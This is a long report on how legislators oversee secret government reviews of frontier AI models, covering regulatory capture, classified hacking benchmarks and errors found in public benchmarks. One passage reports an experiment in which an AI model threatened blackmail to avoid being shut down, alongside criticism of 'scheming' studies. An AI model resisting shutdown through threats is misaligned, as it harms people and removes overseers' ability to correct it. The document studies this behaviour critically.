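Members found it easier to use a demonstration that they could discuss in public. In another April session, presenters showed them how AI models without working safeguards could help someone plan a bombing or a school shooting. Representative August Pfluger told reporters as he left that getting this help had taken only a short time typing in questions, and he called for guardrails. Andy Ogles, another Republican, said that Congress was "light years behind".

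In May, Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model live to members of the Homeland Security Committee, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). A source told CyberScoop that the members asked whether the federal government was using the model and where CISA stood. Their committee oversees CISA and could have asked the agency instead of the company. Ogles, who was planning a subcommittee hearing on Mythos, missed the demonstration, as did the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, whom staff were to brief. Both had other commitments, so better access would not have helped them.

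After the Anthropic order and the request to OpenAI, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August. The letter, Senator Schiff's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), has nine questions. They include:

- what standards officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking
- how a company can see the case against it and rebut it
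- how officials distinguish a single way round a model's safeguards from an ability that nobody can make safe
- what law lets officials demand changes to a model informally, and how they keep a record of such demands

The senators asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This was sensible, because they could have quoted the unclassified part in debate and shown it to any expert. One of the five, Mark Warner, is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He may already have known some of the classified answers, but he could not have used them in public.

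No reply seems to have become public. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026) reported that none of the officials' offices immediately answered questions from the press. The senators may have received a classified reply, or one that they chose not to release. But the framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators wrote to ask how much the industry had influenced it, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

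Without the official evidence, the five senators had to argue from public information. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the Anthropic order. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought customers chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that unpredictability made the problem worse (Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). Officials might have had evidence on who was right, since the senators had asked for their assessment of this question.

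On 14 September Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted officials to explain how they tested frontier models, how they kept advanced chips and other technology from China, and how they would defend hospitals, water systems and elections against AI-enabled attacks. His statement did not include a date or a list of officials who would attend, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). There is no public sign that the briefing took place.

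Schumer had been more successful in July 2023, when he was majority leader and a Democrat was president. About 70 senators attended a classified session on AI with the deputy defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and others, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. Senators came out with general impressions. Tim Kaine said he had a "more granular understanding" of what America and China could do, and Todd Young was reassured that officials were taking the subject seriously (Fox News' *Senators leave classified AI briefing confident but wary of ‘existential’ threat* (2023)). Senators can learn from such a briefing that a problem deserves attention, but it gives them little they could use to write or defend a clause in a bill.

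By September 2026 Young, a Republican, had asked the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to arrange formal talks on AI threats between the National Security Council, AI developers and cybersecurity experts (Gold (2026), *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). In November two senators, one from each party, warned the head of the Super Intelligence Force that AI-enabled attacks were outpacing the country's defences. The incidents they cited, such as AI finding flaws in a widely used programming language, had already been in the news (*US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026)).

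Lack of time and disagreement among members hindered legislation that autumn more than secrecy did, and even a perfect briefing would not have resolved either. When Schumer made his request, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Its Republican speaker warned that emergency regulation would mean losing the race with China, while another Republican wanted a special session on AI. Democrats disagreed about whether to pause the most advanced systems or just require tougher reviews, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

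By December, though, members were designing rules for the reviews that the framework covers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Schiff's, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Its drafters would benefit from knowing how the voluntary reviews had gone, including how often 30 days was too short and how many serious faults testers found, but none of this is public. If officials have told Schiff in confidence, he can use the information to draft the bill but not to persuade a doubtful colleague in open debate.

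### A briefing without the memo

Even the intelligence committees' staff don't always get the most important document. On 24 November the FBI, the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence gave them a classified briefing on possible Chinese intelligence links around Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for allegedly breaking American export controls on chips. The officials left out their most sensitive information and a classified memo prepared under Rubio's supervision. The staff asked for a copy of the memo, according to *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026), which relied on reports in two newspapers. It is not public whether they received one.

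The staff at least knew that the memo existed, so they knew what to ask for. The agencies may have had a good reason to leave it out. It may have identified an informant, for example, but then they could have offered a version without the name. They can also point out that accounts of the classified briefing reached two newspapers within about a day, though nobody has shown that congressional staff were responsible.

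Legislators found records that were confidential but not classified more useful. Five days before the briefing, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee had released export licensing records. Lau and colleagues report that these records showed the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had yet shipped. Any member could quote the figure or ask an expert whether it was alarming. The leaders of both parties in the House then backed adding chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill, partly because of the records, but a scandal at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, was already pushing members in that direction.

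### What agencies must report

Congress doesn't have to wait for an invitation, because it can write reporting duties into law. Several recent defence and intelligence acts do this for AI:

- The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on military and intelligence AI, ordered it to update that policy.
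- The act for 2025 requires regular reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.
- The act for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, set up a Pentagon committee on the most advanced future AI. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.
- The intelligence act for 2026, part of the same law, tells the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft, and to report on this work to the intelligence committees.

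These duties mean legislators don't need to know a secret exists before they can ask about it. But Congress passed all four acts before Executive Order 14409, so none of them requires anyone to tell Congress when a model crosses the NSA's classified threshold or when officials ask a company to delay a release. Most of the reports also go to the defence or intelligence committees, while the new AI bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department.

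An agency can also attend a briefing and say very little. The defence act required a classified briefing for the Senate Armed Services Committee on the national defence strategy by 15 September 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, appeared but did not give the expected update, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties voice criticism about Pentagon briefing*. Kevin Cramer, a Republican, called it "just sort of dodge and punt". Jim Banks, also a Republican, said it had answered all his questions, and the chairman refused to discuss a classified session at all. Voters cannot tell whether Cramer or Banks was right, so Colby and the senators faced few consequences.

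### Australian questions to OpenAI

Legislators can also question a company directly. In October 2026, Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI about a breach that the Australian government had learned of on 10 September. Members of parliament don't need a clearance to do this, and a member who gets an evasive answer in person can immediately ask again. In September, American senators of both parties had sent OpenAI written questions about the Hugging Face break-in, but a company can have its lawyers review every line of a written reply.

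OpenAI could explain what had gone wrong, but not what Australian officials did after 10 September or whether they could have told parliament sooner, just as Anthropic was poorly placed to describe CISA's plans. Ministers would have to answer those questions. Australian ministers sit in parliament and take questions whenever it meets, while American cabinet secretaries normally appear only when a committee calls them. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

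An Australian minister can still refuse to answer on security grounds, and Australian law has long barred the parliamentary intelligence committee from reviewing particular operations. Three weeks of silence might be reasonable if officials spent them confirming the breach or warning other victims before attackers could exploit the same weakness. A dated record of their actions would show whether they did, and the government could probably publish much of it once the weakness was fixed.

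## How overseers come to depend on the agencies they oversee

A committee that oversees a secret agency gets most of its information from that agency, and may get less if it challenges the agency. Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in ordinary industries, called regulatory capture, in which a regulator or overseer steadily comes to favor the interests of those it should be checking. Theories of capture explain part of what goes wrong with oversight of secret agencies. But a committee may also neglect an agency because its members are busy, or side with it because the agency is right.

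### Theories from ordinary industries

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry gains a lot from a favourable rule, so it offers politicians votes and money. Each voter loses only a little, so she has no reason to study the rule. One of his examples, the American quota on imported oil, cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been just as happy with half that sum in cash, but they would have had to share it with every new refiner. Stigler therefore expected powerful industries to seek rules that keep newcomers out. The federal board that licensed airlines had not let in a new major carrier since 1938.

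Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". An essay in ProMarket complains that his phrase "as a rule" is too strong, and his evidence was mixed. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, he admitted that the results were not robust.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) argued that capture arises because the regulator knows things Congress doesn't. Suppose a firm can do a job for $60 million, but Congress thinks it might cost $100 million and pays that much. The firm keeps an extra $40 million as long as the regulator, who knows the true cost, says nothing. It can afford to reward her generously for her silence, perhaps with a well-paid job later. In their model, an interest group has more power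 when it benefits from Congress's ignorance, because the regulator can hide evidence but can't invent it. Congress can respond by reducing what the firm stands to gain.

A regulator may also favour an industry without expecting anything in return. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2013) calls this cultural capture. Regulators tend to agree with people who belong to their own group, as they see it, who have higher status, or whom they know socially. According to ProMarket's summary of Kwak's argument, banks seem to have convinced federal regulators before the 2008 crash that deregulation was good for the public. Such influence is hard to prove. Kwak wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology, and he conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions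 always have too many possible causes.

### What changes when the industry is a spy agency

Contractors can donate to campaigns even though the intelligence agencies they work for can't. POGO's *Has Political Spending Defanged Intel Watchdogs in Congress* reports that members of the two intelligence committees received $3.7 million from the political committees and employees of the 20 largest intelligence contractors between 2005 and October 2013. That is roughly $12,000 a year for each member. Members from Maryland, home of the NSA, received the most. But many of these contractors also sell ordinary weapons, so the money may have had nothing to do with intelligence. Secrecy also makes lobbying harder, because a contractor can't advertise a classified satellite as it would a fighter plane.

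In Laffont and Tirole's model, the committee would be the regulator, the spy agency would be the firm, and voters and the rest of Congress would be the people who know least. Their regulator sometimes finds out the truth for herself, but a committee sees mostly what the agency shows it, and the agency doesn't have to buy the committee's silence about something the committee never learned.

Kwak's theory is easier to apply to intelligence oversight. Before the Senate and House created their intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. A member who hears about foreign plots every week may come to see the officials who stop them as colleagues.

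The analogy with industry fails in two other ways. When a regulator favours one airline, a rival airline can afford lawyers to complain, but few outsiders have the money, motive and knowledge to challenge the NSA. However, a committee and an intelligence agency should both want to prevent attacks, whereas a bank's profits are not the public's concern. A committee's agreement with an agency is therefore weaker evidence of capture than a bank regulator's agreement with a bank.

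### The agency's hold over its overseers

Agencies can decide both what overseers learn and how they learn it. Good Authority recounts that in August 2020 the director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, said he would cut back briefings to Congress on election security. He blamed leaks and offered written reports, which members can't question in the same way. Democrats protested, but Ratcliffe had the power to decide.

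Agencies also influence who may look at their records. The Government Accountability Office could supply Congress with experienced auditors, but it was kept out of the CIA for more than forty years at the agencies' insistence, according to Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*. When she wrote, about 1,000 of its staff had Top Secret clearances, but only 73 had clearances for the most sensitive intelligence. A 2010 bill let the director of national intelligence decide what the office could audit. Senator Daniel Akaka, who was not on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had led the effort to give the office a larger role, and the committee was only cautiously supportive, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Oversight Steps Back from Public Accountability*.

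Congress has accepted much of this dependence voluntarily. An opinion piece from the Cato Institute notes that legislators could write the classification system into law but have mostly left it to presidents. It calls for an inquiry led by members who have shown they won't back down when an agency objects, with only token places for the intelligence committees.

An agency that can't persuade the intelligence committees, which authorise programmes, can try the appropriations committees, which provide the money. In 2004 Senator Rockefeller revealed that the Senate Intelligence Committee had twice voted, with support from both parties, to end a secret satellite programme, and that the appropriators had overruled it. *The New York Times* reported that the programme's cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that the satellites could take pictures only by day and in clear weather. Two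 former members of the House Intelligence Committee testified that agencies regularly bypassed the committee by going to the appropriators. Secrecy helped them do this, since few other legislators could see the dispute.

People also move between the oversight committees and the agencies. George Tenet ran the Senate intelligence committee's staff before he ran the CIA. Porter Goss was a CIA officer, then chairman of the House intelligence committee, then director of the CIA. A staff member who hopes for such a job may avoid antagonizing the agencies. But former officers know which questions to ask, and Congress may have too few of them. Zegart found that only two of the 535 members of the 2009–10 Congress had ever worked in an intelligence agency, while a third or more of the armed services committees' members typically had military experience.

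### Few votes in secret work

Zegart thinks that members neglect intelligence mainly because it doesn't help them win elections. She and Julie Quinn called this the "electoral disconnection" in a 2010 article. A representative from Iowa learns about farming because farmers vote for her and explain their problems for free. Almost no district has a group of voters who care about intelligence in this way, and a member can't tell her constituents what she achieved in a secret hearing. Zegart's figures suggest that members respond to these incentives.

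| Measure | Intelligence committee | Other committees |
|---|---|---|
| House hearings in 2005, open and closed | 23 | 77 (Energy and Commerce), 91 (Oversight), 104 (Foreign Affairs) |
| Bills a Senate committee considered each year, 1985–2005 | 6 | 118 (Foreign Relations), 161 (Banking), 241 (Commerce) |
| Senate members who served at least ten years, 1975–2008 | 15% | 30% (Armed Services), 31% (Banking) |
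| House members who served that long | 5% | 23% (Banking), 32% (Armed Services) |
| Change in Senate committee staff, 1977–2007 | down 15% | up 59% (Armed Services) |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they appear. The Commerce Committee handles bills on everything from fishing to telephones, while a single yearly bill covers most of the intelligence agencies' work. Members also check agencies through private calls, and the prospect of a hearing can stop an official from acting foolishly, as Zegart acknowledges. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* points out that researchers have mostly measured how much oversight occurs and know almost nothing about how well it works.

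The rows on length of service are more telling, since a member needs years to learn the subject. They partly reflect term limits, which the Senate dropped for its intelligence committee in 2005 and the House still had when Zegart wrote. Supporters say the limits stop members from growing too close to the agencies. Zegart replies that Congress never applied this reasoning to the armed services committees, which deal with the same problem. She suspects members like the limits because they can soon move to a committee that helps them win votes. If she is right, the limits supposedly protect overseers from capture but leave them more dependent on the agency's explanations.

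She also doubts that oversight would improve much even if secrecy ended and agencies told Congress everything at once, because members would still lack the expertise to ask good questions and the budgetary power to act on the answers.

### When an overseer investigates

A simple model shows how secrecy can discourage an investigation even when the overseer has full access. Suppose she investigates if p(V + R) is greater than c, where:

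- p is the chance of finding a fault
- V is the value to her of getting it fixed
- R is the public credit she would receive
- c is what the investigation costs her in time, staff and goodwill

If p is 0.3, V is 4, R is 6 and c is 2, she expects to gain 0.3 × (4 + 6), or 3, which is more than c, so she investigates. If secrecy removes only the credit, she expects to gain 0.3 × 4, or 1.2, which is less than c, so she does something else with her time. She would still investigate if she could keep a little under half the credit, for instance through a public summary that leaves out the details.

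An agency can also discourage an overseer without reducing the credit she gets for finding a fault. If it withholds so many documents that her chance of finding one falls to 0.15, she expects to gain only 1.5, even if she gets all the credit. It can also make the search take longer by requiring her staff to drive to a distant reading room.

The numbers are invented, but the example shows that oversight can be weak without capture. The overseer in the model owes the agency nothing, would like the fault fixed, and may even suspect that something is wrong. Replacing her with someone more independent would change little unless the newcomer placed a higher value, V, on the repair. With these numbers, V must exceed about 6.7 for an overseer who receives no credit.

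### The Senate's study of CIA detention

Some overseers do investigate an agency that resists. In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to study how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after 2001. The CIA made the committee's staff read its documents in a building it controlled in Virginia, and in 2010 it removed about 900 documents that it had given the staff. In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders that his officers had searched the staff's part of the computer network. A CIA lawyer asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. The CIA's inspector general then found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised.

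The committee finished its study anyway, using more than six million pages of records. In December 2014 it published a summary of about 500 pages, which concluded that the CIA had repeatedly misled the White House, Congress and the Justice Department about the programme. The committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, called the study "by far the most important oversight activity" in its history. The following year Congress wrote limits on interrogation into law.

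This is strong evidence that a committee can check an agency it depends on for documents. It also fits the model, because the likely gain from investigating was very large, even though the burden was too. President Bush had acknowledged the programme in 2006, and in 2007 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed tapes of interrogations. The committee therefore had good reason to think it would find faults, and it could expect public credit.

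The committee had done much less while the programme was secret. Most of its members first heard about it in September 2006, on the day Bush told the public. By the time they voted for a study, President Obama had banned the CIA's harshest methods, so the study came too late to improve the decisions it examined. Republicans on the committee withdrew from the work within months and later objected that the staff had interviewed no CIA officers, which a criminal inquiry had made difficult. The study shows that overseers can reconstruct what a secret agency did, though not that they can stop a mistake in time.

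Feinstein also defended the NSA's collection of phone records after Snowden exposed it in 2013, while her committee was fighting the CIA over the study. If she had simply fallen under the agencies' influence, she would not have fought the CIA. She may have judged the NSA's programme necessary and the CIA's shameful, and voters could now examine her reasons for both views.

### Agencies that depend on AI companies

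Officials who test frontier models depend on the companies that build them, so an oversight committee may depend on an agency that depends on a company. The companies have the models, the best-paid specialists and most of the testing experience. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, a few firms have most of the resources, and officials know less than those firms do. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the AI institute Mila, adds that regulators can't match private salaries. They can borrow staff from companies, but those staff may expect to go back.

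Companies have trusted Britain's AI Security Institute enough to let it test models before release, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), but it can't force them to provide access. Its need for good relations with them creates a risk of capture and makes tougher enforcement less attractive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises the lack of any requirement to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses. Parliament may therefore not know whether the institute skipped a model because it seemed harmless or because the company refused access.

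Private testers have the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that they may soften their conclusions to keep access to future models. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices with privileges like those of employees. This should give evaluators more information, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation still relies on the companies' goodwill. Companies have reportedly limited what evaluators can see and given them very little time to produce results.

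A tester may soften a report even if she cares only about safety. Suppose a government centre finds a serious fault in a company's model, and there is a 50% chance that the company will stop submitting models if the centre publishes it. The company would otherwise submit ten more, and one in four would have a serious fault that only the centre would catch. By publishing, the centre exposes one fault but can expect to miss 1.25 others. If it can get the first fault fixed privately, it has even more reason not to publish. Over time, though, the public would see only mild reports, whether or not the models were safe. A legal duty to submit models would remove the dilemma.

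The government also needs the companies' products. The NSA reportedly kept using Anthropic's Mythos during the company's legal dispute with the Pentagon. But the companies depend on the government too, and a Commerce Department fully captured by them probably would not have issued its June order against Anthropic.

### What experts saw in 2024, and the framework of 2026

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, conducted in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts who did not work for developers of general-purpose models. Most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the companies' influence. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss, as an important channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and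 control of information in nine.

A former congressional staff member said companies preferred to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics. Another expert recalled that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer had moved to Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. The second seat was a small advantage and isn't evidence that any law changed.

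Most interviewees feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. None thought companies were trying to influence which institutions would govern AI. These opinions come from a small sample and date from before the government had a review process to influence. They are now mainly useful as a record of what experts expected.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a more recent and harsher critique, Birhane, Angius and colleagues accuse governments of complicity with large AI companies. They counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, including disputed readings of competition and privacy law. But these mechanisms are ways of seeking influence, so the count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

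The White House's unpublished framework raises the question of competition. Some of the leading companies had reportedly commented on a draft, and those at the August briefing agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Nobody has shown that the companies wrote any of the framework. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, complained that the public can't see which firms are shaping the framework or judge the benchmarks they have to meet.

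Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights worry that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Nolan reports that even companies with open models weren't sure whether they could submit them. The fear that rules would favour established firms echoes Stigler's argument. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that even useful safety rules can weaken competition because large firms cope with the paperwork more easily.

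But the framework is poorly suited to keeping rivals out, because the leading companies voluntarily delay their releases while developers of open models can release theirs immediately. Some observers told Nolan that this could help companies trying to catch up. Small developers may be hurt by not having the label but helped by avoiding the delay, and nobody outside the process has the evidence to say which effect is larger.

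### Telling capture from honest agreement

Suppose an overseer approves 19 of an agency's 20 proposals. She may be under the agency's influence, or the proposals may be good. If independent specialists read the same 20 files and also reject only one, her record looks reasonable. If they reject eight, something is wrong with her review, but the cause may be too little time or expertise rather than the agency's influence.

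Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a stricter standard for accusations of capture. An accuser should say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could contradict, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry sought this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. The same standard can be applied to an agency accused of capturing a committee.

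| Accusation | Did policy depart from the public interest? | Did those who gained cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriators saved a satellite programme that the Senate Intelligence Committee had voted to end | Probably, if the reports of its cost and limits were right | Plausibly, since agencies often went round the committee, but the public record of this case is thin |
| The framework leaves out open models | Disputed, because nobody can recall them but a review might burden only American developers | Nobody has shown that any company asked for it |
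| The framework is secret | Probably, at least for any parts that contain no real secrets | Nobody has shown this, and officials had reasons of their own to avoid scrutiny |

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful than it should be. The framework could have been shaped to favour a company's interests and still catch dangerous faults, so proof of influence would not by itself justify abolishing the framework.

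The successive drafts and the companies' comments would be the best evidence. If the first draft covered open models, a company objected, and the next draft left them out, the accusation would be fairly strong. If the text already excluded open models before any company saw it, the comments can't have caused the exclusion, and an accuser would have to look for earlier conversations.

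## What outside experts can check when tests are classified

Independent specialists can show whether an overseer was right to agree with an agency only if they can see the agency's evidence. For frontier models, much of that evidence comes from tests, and tests are easy to get wrong. Two prominent public tests turned out to contain well over a hundred faulty tasks each. When a test is classified, few of the people who might notice such faults can read its tasks.

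### Checking a hacking test

Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, and a model must solve 50 to count as a covered frontier model. One task asks it to take control of a simulated water pump. An outside specialist would try the task herself and might find that nobody can solve it because its author left out a file the model needs. She would then check the scoring program. If it only searches for the words "access granted", it will pass a model that prints them without taking control of the pump.

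She would also ask how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. A model may do much better with the right software tools, more time or more attempts. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved over 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The research group Epoch AI, using its own software, got the same model to solve only 11%, according to the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI and Epoch may have used somewhat different problems, but a gap that large could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

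Even a correct score doesn't show how dangerous a model is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings tested. For example, a specialist in water systems might point out that no real utility uses the kind of pump simulated in a test.

Outsiders have caught mistakes of this kind in published research. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute criticised studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developer. The institute said many of them relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known experiment, an Anthropic model threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair to stop him from shutting it down. Most news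 coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had kept closing off the model's other options. Critics could point this out because they knew how the experiment worked, which an official who reads only "the model attempted blackmail" in a classified summary would not know.

What an outsider can still check depends on what officials withhold.

| Withheld | What becomes hard to check |
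|---|---|
| Tasks and scoring program | Whether the tasks can be solved and the scores are right |
| Test settings and records of the model's attempts | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Results | Whether a model's score fits with its scores on public tests |
| Threshold | Whether a given score justifies special treatment |

Executive Order 14409 lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers, according to a summary published by Chambers. But Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. Publishing only the threshold would not help much, because a threshold of 50 tasks out of 100 means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are.

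### Errors in two public benchmarks

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which Epoch AI developed and runs. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the results. A month later it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Scores rose but models' rankings stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's summary of Epoch's posts, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

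Epoch's correction of its own benchmark is also evidence that a closed review can work, since only 12 of the 338 problems are public. Epoch found the errors, fixed them and disclosed how many there were, even though OpenAI, which has an interest in the scores, had funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. But the original review was also closed, and it missed the errors.

The other test, SWE-bench Pro, asks models to make changes to real software. OpenAI did not create it, but had recommended it in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after finding that an older test was unreliable. In July it withdrew the recommendation. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered the 731 public tasks and worked like this:

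1. An automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the scoring tests, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks.
3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They found 249 broken tasks.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. It may be too low, because nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny.

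Some of the scoring tests rejected correct solutions because they required details the instructions didn't mention. Others accepted incomplete solutions. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They might have passed because the scoring was lax or because they had memorized the answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

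These figures don't show how many of the NSA's tasks are faulty. Its staff may be better at writing hacking tasks than mathematicians are at writing problems for AI, and they can use AI to look for mistakes, as Epoch and OpenAI did. The effect of faulty tasks also depends on how officials set the threshold. If 30 of the 100 tasks in the imaginary benchmark are impossible, a model that solves 60% of the others scores 42 and falls below the threshold of 50. But if officials set the threshold by running the same test on a model they already knew to be dangerous, the impossible tasks lowered that model's score too, so the error largely cancels out.

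An agency that finds errors in a secret test also has less reason to admit them. It would have to tell its superiors that some earlier decisions were based on inaccurate scores, and nobody outside would know if it kept quiet.

### The double black box

Checking becomes harder still when an agency uses AI to make its own decisions. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls this a "double black box" in her Just Security essay. The outer box is the security agency, because classification hides its decisions from most people. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and even programmers generally can't tell why it gave a particular answer.

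Deeks gives the example of Defense Department software that searches drone footage for threats and possible targets. An inspector can ask a human analyst why she thought a truck was carrying weapons. If the software picked out the truck, the analyst may not know why, and the inspector will struggle to decide whether anyone broke the law or who was responsible for a mistake. Deeks argues that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink even when officials act in good faith, and that outsiders with different aims help to correct these problems.

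Deeks would like Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI through a law modelled on the covert action statute, or at least to require regular reports on it. She also suggests a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent staff. Within the executive branch, she proposes that lawyers advise early on whether to use a system and what data to train it on, and that several agencies review the riskiest tools together. She also sees allies, state governments and technology companies as checks, because they know some of the secrets and can refuse to cooperate.

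Most of these remedies involve people with legal or political power, who may not know how to test software. But an inspector doesn't need to understand how a system works to measure how often it is wrong. If she had 1,000 video clips in which people had already identified the weapons, she could count how many weapons the software missed and how many farm tools it mistook for rifles. Testing is more important because the software's workings are opaque (the inner box), but government secrecy (the outer box) limits who can do it. The staff of a joint committee could learn to ask for such counts.

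### What a specialist gives up for a clearance

Outside specialists need a security clearance to read classified tasks, and getting one can take longer than the review. In early 2025 the Pentagon's vetting agency took about eight months to process a typical Top Secret case. A specialist who applied on the day a company handed over its model would get clearance about seven months after the 30-day review ended. Officials therefore have to choose reviewers well in advance, and they have to do without many of the best ones because a clearance normally requires American citizenship.

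A clearance can also restrict what an outside expert says afterwards. People who get access to compartmented intelligence agree, for life, to submit any writing that might draw on it for government review before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced such a promise by letting the government claim a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified intelligence. A researcher who regularly publishes on how AI models break into networks might therefore reasonably decide not to read the NSA's tasks.

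These restrictions make a reviewer's praise less informative. If she is allowed to say that a test is sound but not that its tasks are broken, people who hear nothing from her can't tell whether she found no problems or was barred from describing them.

An agency can also get the review it wants without pressing anyone to lie. If ten qualified specialists think its methods are good and ten think they are poor, it can appoint five from the first group. All five will give their honest opinion, and the agency will have a unanimous report.

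### JASON

JASON, a group of independent scientists with clearances, partly avoids this problem because it chooses its own members. It has advised the government since 1960. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended its sponsorship after JASON refused to admit three people DARPA had picked. Another Pentagon office took over the funding.

JASON's members have also studied questions that generals might have preferred to leave alone. In 1967, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, war games suggesting that nuclear weapons might help in Vietnam alarmed some members, as did an officer's remark about using one from time to time. Four members wrote a secret report concluding that such weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage and could expose its own forces to nuclear attack. The public could not read the report until the early 2000s, and it is unclear whether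 it changed anyone's mind.

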